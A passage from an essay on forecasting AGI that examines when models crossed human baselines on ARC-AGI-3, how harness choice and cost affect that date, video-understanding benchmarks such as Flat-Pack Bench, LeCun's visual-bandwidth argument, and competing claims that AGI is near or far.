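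Other features of the wording had larger effects. Researchers asked to name the year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined date was 2116. For questions this broad, a difference of a few years due to the interface would be hard to distinguish from noise.

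### When did AI reach the human level on ARC-AGI-3?

A crossing date is the first date when a model's score passes a human score. The table lists the main ARC-AGI-3 scores by date, as given on ARC Prize's results page. All model scores from July onwards come from the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | none |
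| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | none |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two human bars are the average tester's score, about 48% by OpenAI's estimate, and the full baseline of 100%.

| Human bar | Crossed on the Standard harness | Crossed with the adapter |
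|---|---|---|
| Average tester, 48% | 2 September | 2 September |
| Full baseline, 100% | Not by early December | 17 November, or 2 September if 99.9% is close enough |

The choice of harness doesn't change the date when AI matched the average tester, because scores on the Standard harness jumped from 30.2% to 62.7% in one release. But it does affect whether AI has reached the full human baseline at all, so two forecasters who agree on every score in the table could still disagree about whether AI had matched people by November.

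The 48% comes from the public games, and nobody has published an average tester's score on the semi-private ones. Any bar between 30.2% and 62.7% gives the same crossing date, so the semi-private games could be much harder or easier for people without changing it. If the average tester would score 70% on them, the Standard crossing moves to Fable 5.2 in November. It might instead move to late September, when ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4% but doesn't say which harness it used.

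Other assumptions are less safe. ARC Prize never published an adapter score for Opus 5, and an 18-point gain from the adapter would have taken the model past the average tester on 24 July. If any harness is allowed, the crossing moves back to 9 July, with GPT-5.6 Sol, which later scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema. The effort setting also matters, since Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort on the Standard harness and would not have crossed even the lower bar.

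Requiring AI to be cheaper than people would change the result again. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. Astra's cheapest run with the adapter cost $17,332. That run covered at most the benchmark's 110 non-public games, so it cost at least $157 a game, or about nine times what a person earned for solving one. Astra therefore met only the "better" half of the survey's standard, "better and more cheaply".

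### "Models fail at what any child can see, so AGI is far off"

In 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argued that such results are a reminder that leading models are not close to AGI and still struggle with problems that are easy for humans. It saw no reason to expect progress fast enough to reach AGI within five years. The argument needs four premises:

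- The failure is real and doesn't come from the input.
- It shows that the model lacks a capacity.
- AGI requires that capacity.
- Building it will take a long time.

The argument works only if all four claims hold. A reader who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. AGI may still be far off for other reasons, so if this argument is weak, that isn't evidence that AGI is near.

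The failure is real in some of the cases but not in others. Much of the poor play on ARC-AGI-3 came from a harness that deleted the model's reasoning. SpookyBench is inconclusive because nobody knows how many frames reached the models. Vinoground is better evidence, since most of the gap between people and models remained when people also saw 32 frames.

*Flat-Pack Bench* (2026) is a harder and more practical test, with 602 multiple-choice questions about matters such as which parts join and in what order, based on 50 videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. Coloured outlines mark the parts, so nobody has to guess what "the top railing" means. People scored 94.2%, GPT-5 37.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.9%. Always choosing the most common answer for each kind of question would score 26.7%.

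The researchers also made versions of the videos that contained only hand-picked key frames, so the models didn't have to find the right moments. In the main tests, the type of video had little effect on accuracy, so frame sampling is unlikely to explain most of the gap. But a bad choice of frames can still lower accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 33.7% to 25.6% when another program picked the frames.

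The human score is the majority answer of three computer science students, who didn't take the test with key frames alone. The claim in these arguments that "any child" could do the task is usually an assumption, because the human scores in the video tests come from adults. Any child may well be able to follow a cup across a table, but it is less obvious that any child could track one of several identical shelf supports through a long video.

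**A failure may show a missing capacity.** Failures on letters and on ARC-AGI-3 turned out to be poor evidence of one. Extra training nearly eliminated GPT-4o's errors on the letter r, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better at the games once its harness kept its reasoning. In video, the ability is partly there, since training helped one model use the same 32 frames better, though it stayed far below people. The tested models seem most likely to lack the capacity to follow a furniture part from one moment to another. On the questions that required this, GPT-5 scored 25.7%, which is no better than guessing.

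**AGI requires the capacity.** This depends on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives points for different mental abilities. Visual processing is worth 10% of the total, which the paper divides as follows:

| Visual ability | Weight |
|---|---|
| Perception: interpreting images and videos | 4% |
| Generation: making images and short videos | 3% |
| Reasoning: solving spatial and visual problems | 2% |
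| Scanning: searching a complex scene quickly | 1% |

Perception has five tasks, and two of them use video. In one, the model describes a clip, and in the other, it spots what is odd in a clip. A model gets 2% if it is proficient at one or more of the five tasks and 4% only if it is proficient at all of them. A model that failed both video tasks but did everything else well could still score 98%.

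That total would look very close to AGI, although the model couldn't watch someone assemble a shelf and say which screw came next. The weights reflect how much each ability counts in the definition, which is a different matter from how long it takes to build. If AGI requires every component and component i arrives at time Tᵢ, then

T(AGI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

so a component worth 2% can determine the whole date. If a score of 95% is enough, the same component need not delay anything. Someone who argues from video failures to a late date for AGI is relying on the stricter requirement and should say so.

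ARC Prize also defines AGI strictly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A lasting inability to learn from video would disqualify a system under this definition, but might matter little under one based on office work.

**It will take a long time.** This premise has the worst record. When the forum post appeared in 2025, o3 had scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The best score was about 54% at the start of 2026, and GPT-6 scored 95.0% in September. The post had also named ARC-AGI-3 as a future reminder of the same point. Models' scores on that benchmark rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, using ARC Prize's plain harness.

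These results don't prove that video will go the same way. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* says language models have made no progress on six problems: learning from video, hierarchical planning, continual learning, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The claim about planning and generalization is now hard to defend, given how Astra plays unfamiliar games. The claim about video has held up better, but we can't infer how long a problem will take to solve from the fact that it is unsolved.

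### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues more generally for the importance of sight. He estimates that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision alone (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*). He concludes that AI must learn from the world as well as from language. His proposed method, JEPA, predicts an abstract description of what happens next in a scene and ignores unpredictable details.

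The sum is easy to check. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, which quotes LeCun making the same comparison. In the 2024 interview in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he put the capacity of the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second. That gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

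which was about 50 times the text he was comparing it with. The more recent figure of 10¹⁴ implies a rate of under 2 megabytes a second. Other estimates of the optic nerve are lower still, at 1 to 10 megabits a second, and there are eight bits in a byte.

| Assumed rate | Bytes seen by age four | Bytes of text for comparison | Sight divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes a second (LeCun, 2024) | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 50 |
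| About 1.7 megabytes a second (implied in 2026) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| 10 megabits a second | 7 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 0.7 |
| 1 megabit a second | 7 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 0.07 |

Estimates of the ratio between how much data children see and how much models read vary by a factor of about 700, so the claim that children see far more depends on which estimates are right. It is safer to say that a child gets a very large amount of data without reading anything.

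Bytes are also a poor measure of what someone can learn. By this count, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives as many bytes through the optic nerve as one who watches a cook. The nerve's capacity is only an upper limit on the information that reaches the brain, and most of what arrives repeats what came a moment earlier.

A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* raises the stronger objection that the comparison should include blind and deafblind people, who become intelligent with much less sensory data. LeCun answers in the IBM article that blind children learn through touch. Touch can teach a child about solid objects and space, but the bandwidth argument holds only if touch supplies data at a rate close to that of sight. If much less data is enough for intelligence, then the amount of data isn't what current AI lacks.

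The commenter also points out that leading models train on images as well as text, so a comparison with sighted people should count the images too. This makes the figures harder to use against current models, but it doesn't affect LeCun's point about systems that learn only from text.

The bandwidth argument helps a forecaster a little in judging whether AGI needs visual learning, but hardly at all in estimating how long that would take. The game results count against the argument's strongest form, since Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar spatial puzzles from text. The furniture videos fit a weaker form, in which reading and still images teach a model a lot about space but leave it bad at following moving objects.

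### "Models match people once the interface is fixed, so AGI is near"

The opposite argument became popular in September 2026. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, and a few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The argument also depends on four premises: fixing the interface removes the gap, the fix itself adds no ability, the tests cover what AGI requires, and the remaining gaps will close quickly.

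Fixing the interface removed the gap for letters and nearly removed it for ARC-AGI-3, but it didn't close the gap for video. Giving models more frames left most of the gap on TimeBlind and widened it on Vinoground, and models still did poorly on the furniture questions with hand-picked frames. People who make this argument tend to cite the cases where the fix worked.

Whether a fix adds ability depends on what it does. Astra's adapter preserves the model's own reasoning and contains no information about the games, so it doesn't add ability. Schema is a more doubtful case, because people designed it to make a model write and test the rules of each game. Banwait's model solved a harder level of one game only after Banwait explained what the objects were for, so a person had done the part of the task that the game was meant to test. If an AI needs such help with each new job, its score overstates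 how general it is.

The premise about what the tests cover is the weakest. ARC Prize itself says saturating ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most of the world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive and says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects the model to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also knew of no AI that had done any of the ten tasks in a bet he made with Miles Brundage in 2024.

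Forrester complains that critics keep changing what counts as AGI. Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI and then turned to the ten tasks, some of which Forrester thinks would require superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, since a forecast is useless if its target changes whenever a model gets close. But Huang named no target, and ARC Prize had said, before anyone saturated its benchmark, that doing so would not amount to AGI.

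The last premise, that the remaining gaps will close quickly, relies on the speed of recent progress. A company can change a memory setting in an afternoon. But if a model can't follow a part through a video even when it gets the important frames, no known setting will fix that, and forecasters can't use the speed of earlier fixes to predict when that gap will close.

Both arguments generalize too far from limited evidence. Pessimists mistook failure under one set of conditions for a missing ability, and optimists mistook success on one repaired test for general ability. The evidence better supports the pessimists on video and the optimists on unfamiliar games.

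### Have format gaps closed faster than gaps in video?

The available scores suggest so.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 50% to 60%, average tester, depending on the estimate |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | About 48%, average tester on public games |
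| TimeBlind | 48.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 45.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98.2% |
| Flat-Pack Bench | 33.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 32.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.2% |

The two TimeBlind scores come from different research groups that used different frame settings, so the small drop means little. The Flat-Pack Bench scores come from one group and are easier to compare. They differ by five questions out of 602, so the newer Gemini model was no better than the older one.

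The evidence is still weak, mainly because the video results stop too early. Neither video test in the table has a published score for GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and the newest model in either row was available by May 2026. If the ARC-AGI-3 results had stopped at the benchmark's launch in March, they would have shown models scoring near zero and missed the fastest progress, which came just afterward. Companies also advertise their ARC scores and have much less reason to work on a test about flat-pack furniture.

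The grouping is also somewhat circular, because researchers usually attribute a gap to the harness or format after changing one of them has closed it. Gaps that remain after such changes go into the other group, so those in the first group are bound to appear to close faster. The ARC scores aren't a pure example of a format gap either. Most of the rise from 7.8% to 79% happened on the plain harness, which suggests that the models themselves got better at reasoning or keeping notes.

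A forecaster can still use the distinction. Suppose a model fails a new test, and the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the input is to blame. Suppose also that 90% of input problems disappear within a year, compared with 30% of real gaps in ability. The chance that the model will pass within a year is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

Now somebody gives the model every relevant frame at full size, and it still fails. If that lowers the chance of an input problem to 10%, the forecast becomes

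0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

The percentages are invented, and the 30% is the one nobody can yet estimate well. The most useful new evidence would be late-2026 models' scores on the existing video tests, with the same frame settings as before.
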